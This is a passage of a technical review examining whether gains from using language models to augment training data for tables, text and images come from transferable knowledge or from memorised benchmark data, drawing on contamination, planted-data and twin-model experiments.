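# Telling real gains from memorised data: testing language models on datasets released after their training cutoff

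## What a gain is and how earlier exposure could produce it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Practitioners now add these models to machine-learning pipelines built for other tasks, such as sorting patents into categories or predicting from hospital records which patients have a disease. Usually, the language model supplies extra training material for a conventional learning algorithm, called the downstream learner. In *Data Augmentation using Large Language Models*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe how the model can write new training examples, label existing ones, rewrite them into variants, or share the labelling with human annotators. It can also invent new input variables, called features, or make the final predictions itself.

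These additions often raise scores on public test datasets. But these datasets are on the web, so the language model may have trained on them. Any part of the gain that depends on that earlier training will be missing when someone runs the same pipeline on unpublished data. One way to check for this is to repeat the experiment on datasets released after the model's training cutoff.

Researchers still often don't check whether a model has already seen the test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) looks at five papers on language models for tables. All five rely on public datasets that are almost certainly in the training data, and none analyses the problem.

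### Terms

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which developers fit it to general text. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. A dataset is pre-cutoff for a model if it became public before that date, and post-cutoff if it became public later, so the same dataset can be pre-cutoff for one model and post-cutoff for another. For example, the data-science competition site Kaggle released a table called Spaceship Titanic in 2022. It is post-cutoff for the GPT-4 models whose training data ended in 2021, and pre-cutoff for a later GPT-4 version with data up to December 2023. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) used both the earlier and later versions of GPT-4.

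A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed task and scoring method. Researchers train a model on one portion of the examples and score it on the rest, the held-out test set, so that it cannot do well by memorising answers. This safeguard assumes that the model has not already seen the test examples, but a language model's pretraining text may have included some or all of the benchmark.

In a zero-shot evaluation, the model has seen no examples of the task, and in a few-shot evaluation it has seen only a handful, usually in the prompt. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) counts examples seen in pretraining as well as those in the prompt. Task contamination occurs when the pretraining text includes training examples of the task, which by this definition invalidates a zero-shot evaluation even if the text includes no test examples.

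A model has been exposed to a dataset if its training data included the dataset or text that reveals its contents. Exposure counts as contamination when an evaluation is based on the assumption that the model has not seen the data. Memorisation is the model's retention of information specific to that dataset, ranging from faint, partial recall to word-for-word reproduction.

### The augmentation gain

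The augmentation gain is a difference between two scores:

G = S(with the language model) − S(without it)

Both scores have to come from the same test set and the same downstream learner. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) made such a comparison in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*. They gave GPT-4 a description of a table and had it write code for new features. TabPFN, a learner pretrained on artificially generated tables, then classified the rows with and without those features. The score was ROC AUC, on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

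With GPT-4's help, the pipeline scored 0.9319 on a eucalyptus dataset and 0.9536 on a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe boards. Without GPT-4, TabPFN scored 0.9319 on eucalyptus and 0.6989 on tic-tac-toe, where the researchers had cut the training set because TabPFN already scored perfectly with the full one. So G was zero for eucalyptus and about 0.25 for tic-tac-toe, although the scores with GPT-4 were similar. Even if GPT-4 had memorised the whole eucalyptus table, that did not raise the score.

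The size of a gain doesn't show what caused it. In one run on the tic-tac-toe data, GPT-4 wrote a feature that counts the ways "o" has won. Anyone who knows the rules could write that feature, but the dataset had been public for years before the cutoff. Hollmann and colleagues note that training data from the web may include notebooks about such datasets as well as the datasets themselves.

The "without" score needs care too. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, trained a patent classifier on 165 real patents and then added text written by language models. Micro F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.120 to 0.702. They then trained on the real patents alone, repeating them until the training set was as large as the augmented one, and micro F1 was 0.678. G is 0.024 against this matched baseline, compared with 0.582 against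 the 165 patents without repetition. Most of the apparent gain therefore didn't depend on what the language models wrote, or on anything they might have memorised.

### Three parts of a gain

A gain can contain transferable knowledge, recency and inflation. Transferable knowledge is what the model learned in pretraining that would also help on data it has never seen. Inflation is the part that exists only because of earlier exposure to the test data. Recency, which is easier to overlook, is a model's legitimate advantage on periods close to its cutoff. It arises because training data cover some periods better than others and knowledge goes stale. For example, a model with training data up to early 2026 has a fairly current picture of a city's bike-share scheme in June 2026, while a model from 2022 may have no information about stations that opened since. The newer model has this advantage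 even if it has seen no records from June.

The split follows Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, who divide a forecasting score into skill, recency and leakage. They define inflation by comparison with the error the same model would make if it used legitimate information only. Carried over to a pipeline, that becomes

inflation = S(with the exposed model) − S(with an identical model that never saw the data)

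and the rest of G is transferable knowledge plus recency. The trouble is that the unexposed twin rarely exists. Somebody can subtract the "without" score in an afternoon; the twin's score they have to estimate.

Diabetes is a good test case for where knowledge stops and memorisation begins, because OpenML, a public repository, hosts a widely used table of patients with and without the disease.

A model that has learned from medical text that high blood glucose predicts diabetes has transferable knowledge, which would help even with the records of a clinic that has never published anything. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) gives some evidence that language models draw on this kind of association. It compares prompts that show column names such as Age and Glucose with prompts that hide them, first on old benchmarks and then on newer datasets, including two released in July 2025 and two synthetic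 ones. The difference between the two kinds of prompt held on the newer data, which makes recall of old benchmark records a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out recall, because hiding a column name removes both its meaning and any cue to a memorised table. Transferable knowledge also adds to G only if the downstream learner lacks it. On the OpenML diabetes data, Hollmann and colleagues measured 0.8427 without GPT-4 and 0.8425 with it. TabPFN, the downstream learner, could presumably find the role of glucose in the rows it already had.

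At the other extreme, a model recalls a particular patient's row, including the diagnosis, and any gain from this recall is inflation. Bordt and colleagues showed GPT-4 several consecutive rows from a random place in the diabetes file, asked for the next one, and found evidence that it could reproduce rows exactly. Medical knowledge alone could not produce this result, because the next patient's exact measurements are effectively random to the model. Models can also recall labels. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a probe that alters the context so that any method that learns from it must score zero against the original labels. Eight conventional methods scored zero, but the language model recovered the original labels of the breast cancer and iris datasets almost perfectly.

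The hard case lies between these, where a model has learned the column statistics of this one table, such as its average glucose level and how glucose varies with age. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 had learned the distributions of the diabetes columns. Some of this is general, such as the usual range of adult blood pressure, but the rest is specific to the people in the file. Since the test set comes from the same file, training examples with those proportions will match it unusually well. A search for copied rows won't detect this. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 received only the name and column names of a California housing dataset, along with sample rows from unrelated datasets, and generated new rows with correlations matching the real data, without copying any.

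Whether such statistics count as inflation depends on the claim. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that earlier access is contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed capability. If the claim is that a pipeline works on new datasets, help from this file's statistics is inflation. But the statistics are useful knowledge, however the model learned them, to someone who wants predictions only for further patients from the same population.

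### Kinds of exposure

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) sorts exposure by what the model saw. The mildest kind is exposure to the annotation guidelines, the instructions that told human annotators how to label. These are often public even when the dataset requires a licence. A language model that has learned them can follow the annotators' conventions when it labels or writes examples, so G could rise. The position paper argues for this advantage but doesn't measure it. The advantage would also carry over to new data labelled under the same guidelines, so it is not obviously inflation.

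A model may also have seen a dataset's raw text without its labels, since many language datasets take their sentences from Wikipedia, a staple of pretraining. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation test sentences in the pretraining data of models they trained themselves. When the models saw only the original sentences, or only the translations, scores rose little and inconsistently. When they saw each sentence paired with its translation, scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of agreement with a reference translation. *DCR* (2025) makes the same distinction in its formal definitions, with exposure to test inputs at one level and exposure to inputs together with their labels at the next. However, Sainz and colleagues point out that the links in a Wikipedia page already mark where names begin and end, which is part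 of the answer for some datasets.

Labelled text can raise G the most. Sainz and colleagues regard an experiment as completely invalid if the model was trained on the labelled test set. If the model was trained on only the labelled training set, it can still be compared fairly with other systems trained on that set, but its results can't fairly be called zero-shot or few-shot.

This last point matters particularly for augmentation, because many of the experiments simulate a shortage of data. In *Curated LLM*, Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023) gave their learners as few as 20 real rows, had GPT-4 generate more, and filtered the result. If GPT-4 had seen the full public table, the "with" arm would have drawn on hundreds of labelled rows that the "without" arm never got, and G would rise even if no test row had leaked. On Compas, a public table of criminal defendants, the ROC AUC (in per cent)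 rose from 63.11 to 67.91, slightly above the 67.51 of learners trained on a large set of real rows. Such a high score from 20 rows is suspicious but doesn't prove task contamination, because the score also passed the large-set result on CUTRACT, a medical dataset that requires authorisation and is unlikely to be in the training data. There it rose from 70.12 to 72.50, compared with 72.23 for the large set.

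Li and Flanigan looked for a more direct link by searching the data used to tune two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of their evaluation tasks. They also compared both models with LLaMA, the model both were built on. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a textual-inference task, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca scored 24.2% higher than LLaMA on a task for which the search found no examples, so tuning evidently raises some scores in other ways.

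Exposure of any kind may also fail to raise scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that five copies of a test set in the pretraining data caused no consistent rise, although later training stages could widen the gap between exposed and unexposed models. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, therefore treats whether a model saw the data and how much this changed its score as separate questions. Results from Seedat and colleagues also show that exposure need not produce a gain. With 20 real rows, using GPT-4 lowered the score on Adult, a public census table whose opening rows GPT-4 can reproduce, from 77.45 to 71.48. It raised the score on SEER, an access-restricted cancer registry, from 80.67 to 84.82.

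### The basic test

A gain should shrink on data the model cannot have seen if it comes from earlier exposure to the test data, but persist if it comes from transferable knowledge.

An age comparison compares a model's gains on datasets released before and after its training cutoff. The gain can be smaller on newer datasets even without memorisation, either because those datasets happen to be harder (difficulty drift) or because of recency, which Zhang and Stadie show can produce the same pattern.

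A gain that persists on post-cutoff data is also ambiguous. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that five language models, given 100 examples each, predicted numerical values about as well as the best conventional methods on six post-cutoff datasets. The models explained 76% to 90% of the variance, and the conventional methods explained 83% to 85%. Recall of those exact datasets is very unlikely to explain this result. But three of the six consist of June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published their data for years, so the models may well have seen earlier records from the same services.

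## How memorised data gets into data generated by a language model

When a language model makes a pipeline's final predictions, a memorised answer directly affects the score. If the model writes training examples instead, what it remembers can affect the score only through the downstream learner, a second model trained on those examples. The learner's developers can then truthfully say that they never gave it the test set, even if its score depends on the language model having seen that test set earlier.

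### From the prompt to the score

The pipeline that Seedat and colleagues built for tables is typical. Its prompt describes the dataset, the task and the meaning of each column, then gives the few available real rows as text with their labels. It also instructs the model to use prior knowledge and to produce varied new rows, as if drawing them at random from the same population. The researchers filter the generated rows, train a small conventional classifier on those that remain, and score it on held-out real rows.

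Anything in the generated rows that doesn't come from the prompt comes from pretraining, and this can be a large share. In an experiment with Brazilian Covid-19 patients, each sample of 20 real rows contained at most one patient from the ethnic category "Amarela". Training on GPT-4's rows instead of the 20 real ones raised accuracy for this group by 8.71 percentage points on average. Training on rows from a conventional generator, which had only the 20 real rows to learn from, lowered it by 2.03 points.

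Seedat and colleagues write the true distribution of features X and labels Y as p_R(X, Y), and the distribution of the model's rows as p_Φ(X, Y), where Φ includes the prompt. The closer p_Φ is to p_R, the better the generated rows are as training data. Any such distribution is a product of two factors:

p(X, Y) = p(X) × p(Y | X)

The data a language model generates reflects its estimates of how common each kind of row is and how likely each label is for a given row. Memorisation can make either estimate more accurate.

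The model can reproduce a memorised row, including its label. If the row belongs to the test set, the classifier trains on a test example and its label. If it belongs to the benchmark's training portion, the classifier gets a real labelled example that the researchers meant to withhold. The model can also generate a new patient with the diagnosis that similar patients had in the memorised file, which improves p(Y | X). If the model has memorised only column statistics, such as averages and correlations, it can generate new rows that match them. These rows improve p(X), and they also improve p(Y | X) if the model has memorised how the label varies with the other columns.

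The background text probably helps draw out memorised data, since a distinctive list of columns can identify a famous table. But it also has a legitimate use. With 20 real Covid-19 rows, the downstream score was 0.74 when prompts included the description and column names, and 0.66 when they included only the numerical examples. Access to these records requires authorisation, so recall of the file is unlikely to explain the difference. The description presumably let GPT-4 apply what it knew about age, illness and survival. On a public table, the same difference could come from general knowledge or from recall.

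The filter offers little protection. Seedat and colleagues train a classifier on the few real rows and save it at E points during training. If p_e is the probability that the e-th saved version gives to a generated row's label, they compute

confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e

uncertainty = (1/E) Σ p_e (1 − p_e)

and discard the row when both are below set thresholds. This happens when the classifier firmly and consistently rejects the label. The aim is to remove wrong labels. A row recalled from the real file has its original label, so it should usually pass.

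Searching the classifier's training set for copies of test items finds only the most obvious leaks. Suppose the test set includes a 47-year-old with a glucose level of 148 and diabetes, and the language model generates a 48-year-old with a level of 147 and the same diagnosis. An exact search will not match them, yet for many classifiers a labelled neighbour this close is nearly as useful as the test row itself. A looser search would match them, but it would also flag many rows that were not leaked, because real patients resemble each other too. Recalled labels and column statistics are even harder to find, since they are spread over the whole generated set and cannot be identified from any single row. The search also misses rows recalled from the benchmark's training portion, because it looks only for test items.

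### Sampling a table from its name

Bordt and colleagues' experiment with the California Housing data, a table of 20,640 observations, is an extreme test of how much of a dataset can come out this way without copying, because GPT-3.5's prompt contained the table's name and ten column names but none of its rows.

The results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, the samples clustered around the most common values. As the researchers raised the temperature, the samples spread out until their longitudes and latitudes resembled the real distribution, and at high temperatures some fell outside the range of the data. Only 0.1% of the samples were copies, and on average a sample shared 3.1 of its ten values with the closest real row.

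Some of this could come from general knowledge, such as where Californians live or that people with higher incomes tend to buy more expensive houses, which a model could learn without seeing the file. But general knowledge is a less convincing explanation for rows that match the correlations of one particular table, and GPT-3.5 had certainly seen part of that table, because it could reproduce the opening rows from memory. The experiment shows that a model can pass on a table's statistics with almost no copying, but Bordt and colleagues did not train a classifier on the samples, so it does not show how much this would raise a downstream score.

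Rows copied from the file made up 10.4% of GPT-4's samples, a far higher share than for GPT-3.5. Yet both models failed all 250 attempts when the researchers prompted them for the next row of this file, as they had with the diabetes data. A model can therefore show no memorisation on a standard test and still put copied rows into the data it generates. This may be because the test uses rows from random places in the file, while a model sampling freely can repeat the rows it has memorised best. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also means that finding little copying by one model is weak evidence about its successor.

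### Generated images

Researchers who augment image datasets face the same problem. In *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a classifier can learn to recognise trains from a few photographs, and adds generated pictures of trains to the training set. Stable Diffusion was trained on internet images, probably including many trains and perhaps the benchmark's own photographs. Through the generated pictures, the "few-shot" classifier may in effect have access to thousands of real images. Its score would then rise even if the augmentation method contributed nothing.

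Trabucco and colleagues propose two remedies. The stronger one is to erase the class from the generator's weights by fine-tuning the model so that the class name steers it away from pictures of that class. This takes about two hours per class on a single GPU. The other, which takes less compute, is to leave the class name out of the prompt.

Either way, their augmentation method needs another source of information about what to draw, so it learns a numerical code for a made-up word from the few labelled photographs, starting from a value unrelated to the class. The method then adds noise to a real photograph, and the generator completes the picture from there, with the made-up word in the prompt. The classifier trains on an equal mix of real and generated images.

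The researchers compared this method with ordinary augmentation, which flips and rotates images. On tasks built from Pascal and COCO, two public collections of images of common objects, the method raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points with the classes erased and by up to 10 with only the names hidden. They conclude that part of the larger gain came from what Stable Diffusion had already learned about the classes. An earlier method, which puts the real class name in the prompt, did no better than flips and rotations once they had erased the classes.

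The missing 5 points should not be read as inflation, because erasing "train" removes whatever the generator learned from any picture of a train, and most of that would help with new photographs as well. The procedure may also damage the generator in other ways, or leave traces of the class behind. Hiding the name may remove too little, since the real photograph in the input could be enough to make the generator draw on memorised data. If the erasure worked, the method can gain the remaining 5 points without prior knowledge of the class, which is a stricter standard than being free of contamination.

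The study also includes a more natural test, using a new dataset of drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive weed in the western United States. A search for similar pictures among Stable Diffusion's training images found close-ups of related plants, with the species itself only in 35th place, and no aerial photographs of it. The generator may have learned what the plant looks like from the side, but its training data very probably contained nothing like the test images. The study's method improved accuracy here too, without any need to erase a class.

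### The size of the gain in text classification

For text, the most thorough measurement of what language models add comes from Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*. They trained classifiers 267,300 times on six datasets of news, customer requests and reviews, using 5 to 100 real examples per class, which they call seeds. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B produced up to 15 variants of each seed by paraphrasing it, inserting words or swapping words. Methods that need less computation did the same jobs, for example by translating a text into another language and back, or by inserting gaps at random and having BERT, a much smaller and older language model, fill them.

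The main comparison is between paraphrases from the large models and insertions from BERT. With 5 to 20 seeds per class, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2% to 11% relative to insertion when the researchers adjusted all the classifier's weights, and by 3% to 17% when they used a lighter method of fine-tuning. With 30 or more seeds, the gains fell to 0.5–4% and 1.5–6%, and insertion did better more often. Most individual comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Paraphrasing also cost about 16 times as much.

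So the gain that memorisation might explain is moderate and mostly limited to very small training sets. That pattern doesn't show whether memorisation is the cause, because a classifier with five examples per class has the most to gain from generated data whether the language model remembers the rest of the dataset or is just good at varying a sentence.

Paraphrasing leaves less room for leakage than a prompt that asks for entirely new examples. Each new text takes its label from the seed, so the model has no obvious way to introduce labels it has memorised. The wording could still drift towards other texts that the model remembers from the same collection. But when Cegin and colleagues checked a random tenth of the generated texts by hand, every paraphrase from the large models was valid and kept its seed's label.

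The six datasets were all public before the models' training cutoffs. Cegin and colleagues list as limitations that they do not know whether the two models had trained on any of them or whether this affected the results, and that the comparison might turn out differently on new, unpublished data. Their experiment included no dataset released after the cutoffs that could have tested this.

### Public and access-restricted tables

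Seedat and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 might have seen the data in training when they chose some of their seven datasets. Four, including CUTRACT and SEER, are access-restricted medical datasets, and the other three are freely available. If GPT-4 helped mainly by recalling public data, the gain from augmentation should be much smaller on the restricted datasets.

The table gives the gain in ROC AUC, in percentage points, from training on GPT-4's filtered rows compared with training on the real rows alone. Each gain is an average over four kinds of classifier.

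| Dataset | Access | Gain with 20 real rows | Gain with 200 real rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | restricted | +5.37 | +2.29 |
| MAGGIC | restricted | +4.35 | +0.02 |
| SEER | restricted | +4.15 | +0.93 |
| CUTRACT | restricted | +2.38 | +1.26 |
| Compas | public | +4.80 | +4.88 |
| Drug | public | +4.45 | −0.04 |
| Adult | public | −5.97 | −6.28 |

With 20 real rows, the gains on the restricted datasets average about 4 points, close to those on Compas and Drug. This is good evidence that recall of whole files is not the main source of the gain. The result on Adult also supports this. GPT-4 can reproduce that dataset's opening rows, but before filtering, the generated rows led to a score of 50.39, about as good as guessing.

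On the restricted datasets and on Drug, the gain shrinks as the number of real rows grows, as it should if GPT-4 supplies general knowledge that the classifier could also get from data. Compas is the exception, with a gain that stays near 5 points. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the gain on Compas with 200 rows is only 0.12. GPT-4 may have memorised more of the file, or it may simply be the better model, and one dataset is not enough to tell which.

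The design's weak point is its assumption that models have not seen restricted data. Bordt and colleagues tested a credit dataset from FICO that is available only after registration. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 showed signs of having memorised its rows, but both could give its column names and the form of its values. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct counterexample in PsyTAR, a collection of patients' posts about drug side effects that requires a data use agreement. An estimated 9.5% of PsyTAR's training texts also appeared word for word in RedPajama, a public collection of web text for training language models.

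Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search on GPT-4's training data. Published studies of a restricted registry may also contain averages and correlations that a model could learn without seeing a patient's record. The comparison therefore makes recall of rows an unlikely explanation for the gains on the medical data, but it is weaker evidence against recall of column statistics. It also confounds access with subject matter, since all four restricted datasets are medical and the public ones include tables about incomes and criminal defendants.

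### Word overlap with the test set

A different check is to examine the generated examples themselves. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) use one language model to teach another. They train the student, Llama-2-7B, on a few real examples and find the ones it still gets wrong. The teacher, GPT-3.5, writes new examples similar to those, and the researchers restart the student's training on the enlarged set. They repeat this up to ten times.

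The gains are large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.99% with 74 real examples to 19.56% when 391 generated ones were added. On SNIPS, where the task is to sort spoken commands by intent, it rose from 60.14% with 70 real examples to 92.14% when 38 generated ones were added.

The teacher might have trained on the test data and passed it on, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the generated examples overlapped with the test set. They removed punctuation and very common words from each text, counted the words that a generated example and a test example shared, and divided by the length of the longer one. On GSM8K the overlap averaged 26% and never exceeded 47%. No example passed their warning level of 66% on GSM8K, a legal dataset or film reviews. On SNIPS, three of the 38 generated examples (7.89%) passed it, as did 6.67% on TREC, a set of short questions.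 The highest overlap on both was 80%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the texts, where a few common words make up most of an example.

That is plausible, but real training commands would also overlap with the test commands, since many people ask for the weather in similar words. The check doesn't include a figure for that overlap, so it is hard to say whether three out of 38 is high.

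For SNIPS, a simple count of the commands is more persuasive than the overlap scores. Even if all 38 generated commands had been exact copies of test items, they would have supplied only 38 of the several hundred test answers, far too few to raise accuracy by 32 points. The rise must have come from something the student could apply to other commands. Lee and colleagues credit the focus on the student's mistakes. In their results, adding 35 real commands chosen at random raised accuracy only to 69.71%.

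Memorised test data is harder to rule out in the mathematics problems. The teacher could turn a test problem about shrimp traps into one about apple baskets, with different names and numbers but the same steps, and the two would share few words. To keep the exercises varied, its instructions tell it to avoid copying from the problem in the prompt and, where it must copy, to replace names and numbers. If it treated remembered test problems the same way, the word count would not reveal this. The check therefore rules out extensive copying of test problems but not paraphrasing, and it doesn't test whether the teacher's answers came from memory.

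The student also did better with a stronger teacher. With the same 74 real problems, it reached 11.83% when the teacher was Llama-2-70B and 19.79% when it was GPT-4-Turbo. Greater skill at mathematics would explain the difference, but the stronger teacher may also have memorised more benchmark problems.

### Overlap with the pretraining data

Sun and colleagues searched pretraining data for the examples that a generator would later work from. They studied private text, such as medical notes, that an institution wants to replace with generated text before sharing. The methods they tested use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. This limit covers only what happens after pretraining, so it does not apply to what the generator already learned from records on the web.

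Sun and colleagues first compared datasets. For each one, they measured what share of its training texts appeared exactly in RedPajama, which stood in for the unpublished training data of the Llama models, and how closely text generated by those models resembled the real text. The two measures tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (p = 0.04), where 1 would mean that both ranked the datasets in the same order. But this doesn't show that exposure improved the generated text. Kinds of writing that are common on the web are probably easier for a language model to imitate, whether or not it has seen those particular texts. They acknowledge that differences between the datasets may explain the correlation.

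They therefore ran a second experiment within a single dataset, HoC, which consists of short passages from cancer research. They used OLMo-2, a language model whose pretraining data are public and include about half of HoC's training examples. The researchers assembled several source sets with a growing share of these seen examples, had OLMo-2 generate new text from each set, and trained classifiers on the generated text. All of the classifiers improved as the share of seen examples rose, by up to 3.4%.

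This check comes closer than the others to measuring inflation, because it uses the model's actual pretraining data and measures the downstream classifier's score, not just the realism of the text. But exact matching misses examples that appear in the pretraining data in altered form, so some of the "unseen" texts may have been there too, which would make the measured effect too small.

Sun and colleagues call the experiment fully controlled, but they varied the source texts and kept OLMo-2's training history the same. Passages that appear on the web may differ in other ways from those that do not. For example, they may come from more widely quoted papers or state their findings more plainly, which could make them better source material for any generator. A test of this would be to give the same source sets to a model that had seen none of the passages. If classifiers trained on its output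 improved by a similar amount, exposure would not be the reason. A more decisive experiment would keep the source texts fixed and train two copies of the generator, one with those texts in its pretraining data and one without.

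## How much a known amount of exposure raises scores

Researchers who train their own models can make a matching model that has not seen the test data, which commercial models lack. They train two copies in the same way but add test data to the training text of only one.

Planting examples gives better evidence of cause than any comparison within a finished model. In the OLMo-2 experiment with cancer research passages, for example, the seen and unseen texts might have differed in ways other than exposure. Planting avoids this problem if the researchers choose at random which examples to insert and how often.

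The experiments in this section score the language model's own answers, with no downstream learner. They show how much exposure can improve those answers, but not how much of that improvement would carry over to the gain from augmentation.

### Test questions planted in pretraining

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of language models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same English web text, but one was also trained on planted book passages, biographies, and benchmark questions with their answers. The researchers first removed any web documents that matched the planted text, so they knew how often it appeared in each model's training data. They then randomly assigned each benchmark question to appear between 0 and 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens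 (words or pieces of words). All the planted text made up 0.016% of the larger corpus.

Zhang and Stadie re-analysed the published accuracies of the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged over four benchmarks of commonsense and general knowledge. For each number of copies, they subtracted the clean model's accuracy from the exposed model's. The exposed model scored 0.022 lower on questions with zero copies, so they measured the other differences relative to that gap.

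| Copies of each question | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.011 |
| 4 | +0.075 |
| 16 | +0.207 |
| 64 | +0.380 |
| 256 | +0.403 |

Sixteen copies therefore raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The effect of one copy is too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for four copies is also somewhat uncertain, because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 percentage points between the groups of questions, which suggests some groups were slightly easier than others.

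A single copy of a text can have a larger effect in a smaller corpus. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on 100 billion tokens were more accurate on three benchmarks when the training data included one copy. The effect depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data, and larger models need fewer copies to memorise it.

The exposure helped almost only with the planted questions. On questions from the same benchmarks that had not been planted, the exposed models were mostly no better than the clean ones, and they were worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun or blank refers to. The rise in the table is therefore inflation rather than a better grasp of the task.

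### Twin models with planted outcomes

The Hubble benchmarks have no dates, so they can't show how exposure differs from recency. Zhang and Stadie built a second experiment for this, using yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a country will enter a recession by a certain date.

They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a language model that had only been pretrained, and set a pretend cutoff of April 2026. Of 1,103 questions settled before that date, they dropped those the model already answered confidently and correctly, which left 988. For these, another language model wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes in two versions, one that stated the outcome and one that omitted it but matched the first in topic, source and length. To check the documents, a third model had to answer the question correctly from the first version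 and fail to answer it from the second.

The researchers then trained two copies of the base model on about 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text with the documents mixed in. The treatment model's documents included the outcomes, and the control model's did not. Both runs used LoRA, which takes less compute than full training because it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents, so two training runs covered every number of copies.

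The measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability P and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (P − Y)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Inflation here is the control twin's score minus the treatment twin's.

At dose zero, inflation was −0.003 (confidence interval −0.025 to +0.017), so training on other questions' outcomes gave no general advantage. Inflation rose to about 0.01 with one copy, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64.

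The control twin also beat the original model, by 0.036, on questions that its documents covered, although none of those documents gave the answer. Background information raised scores nearly as much as sixteen statements of the outcome did. If the researchers had compared the treatment twin with the original model, they would have counted this legitimate gain as leakage.

Although scores showed no effect at dose zero, the planted documents did change the treatment twin's answers there. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the treatment twin leaned towards "no" on all questions, and its probability of "yes" was almost 0.10 lower than the control twin's even on questions with no documents. This barely lowered its scores on questions from before the pretend cutoff, most of which did end in "no". It lowered scores more on later questions, which is partly why estimates based on the jump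 in scores at the cutoff were about twice the planted effect. A language model that labels or writes training examples could learn a benchmark's label frequencies in the same way and apply them to examples it has never seen.

### How much partial recall is worth

Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for inflation from a simple model of memory. Let P₀ be the forecast that the model would make from legitimate information. Memory pulls this forecast some of the way towards the true outcome:

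P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY

Here w is the share of the remembered answer that the model uses. At w = 0 it uses none, and at w = 1 it simply repeats the outcome. Subtracting Y from both sides gives

P − Y = (1 − w)(P₀ − Y)

Write b₀ = (P₀ − Y)² for the error without leakage. Squaring both sides shows that the error with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, so

inflation = b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, b₀ is 0.36. With w = 0.3, the forecast rises to 58% and the squared error falls to about 0.176. This reduction of 0.184 is 51% of the reduction from perfect recall (0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51). With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, and the reduction is 75% of the maximum (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Even faint recall reduces the score this much because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the first steps towards the truth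 reduce it most.

The other factor, b₀, limits how much recall can improve the score. If the forecast without recall had been 90%, b₀ would be 0.01, and even perfect recall would hardly change the score. Inflation should therefore be largest on questions that the model would otherwise get badly wrong.

The 51% and 75% apply only to squared errors. For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, Zhang and Stadie suppose that the model reproduces a memorised solution with probability w and otherwise succeeds with the probability p₀ it would have without memorisation. The inflation is then w(1 − p₀), so recalling the solution half the time gives half the inflation of full recall. Augmentation studies mostly report accuracy, F1 or ROC AUC, so the larger percentages should not be applied to them, although the dependence on difficulty probably carries over.

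To test the formula, the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by the control twin's error. They estimated w separately, from how far the treatment twin's probabilities had moved, and got values from 0.24 with one copy to 0.42 with 64. The predicted inflation fell within the confidence interval of the observed inflation in four of the five groups at 16 copies and in three at 64. As predicted, inflation was concentrated on hard questions, and at 64 copies it rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest.

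But the formula predicted too much inflation in the hardest group. The inflation observed there corresponds to a w of only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 in the three easiest groups. One possible reason is that a few documents can't move a model far from a forecast that is both firm and wrong.

Sorting questions by the size of an error can itself distort the result, so Zhang and Stadie sorted them again by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand, and the mismatch was worse. In the most uncertain third, 64 copies produced inflation of 0.053 where the formula predicted 0.127, and 16 copies produced none where it predicted 0.125. Evidently, no single value of w fits all questions. Zhang and Stadie treat the formula as an upper bound for the hardest questions, but it is not an upper bound for all of them, since it slightly underestimated inflation in the second-easiest group at 64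 copies. The formula also assumes that memory never misleads the model, and the experiment covers only one base model and one light form of training.

### Which forms of exposure raise scores

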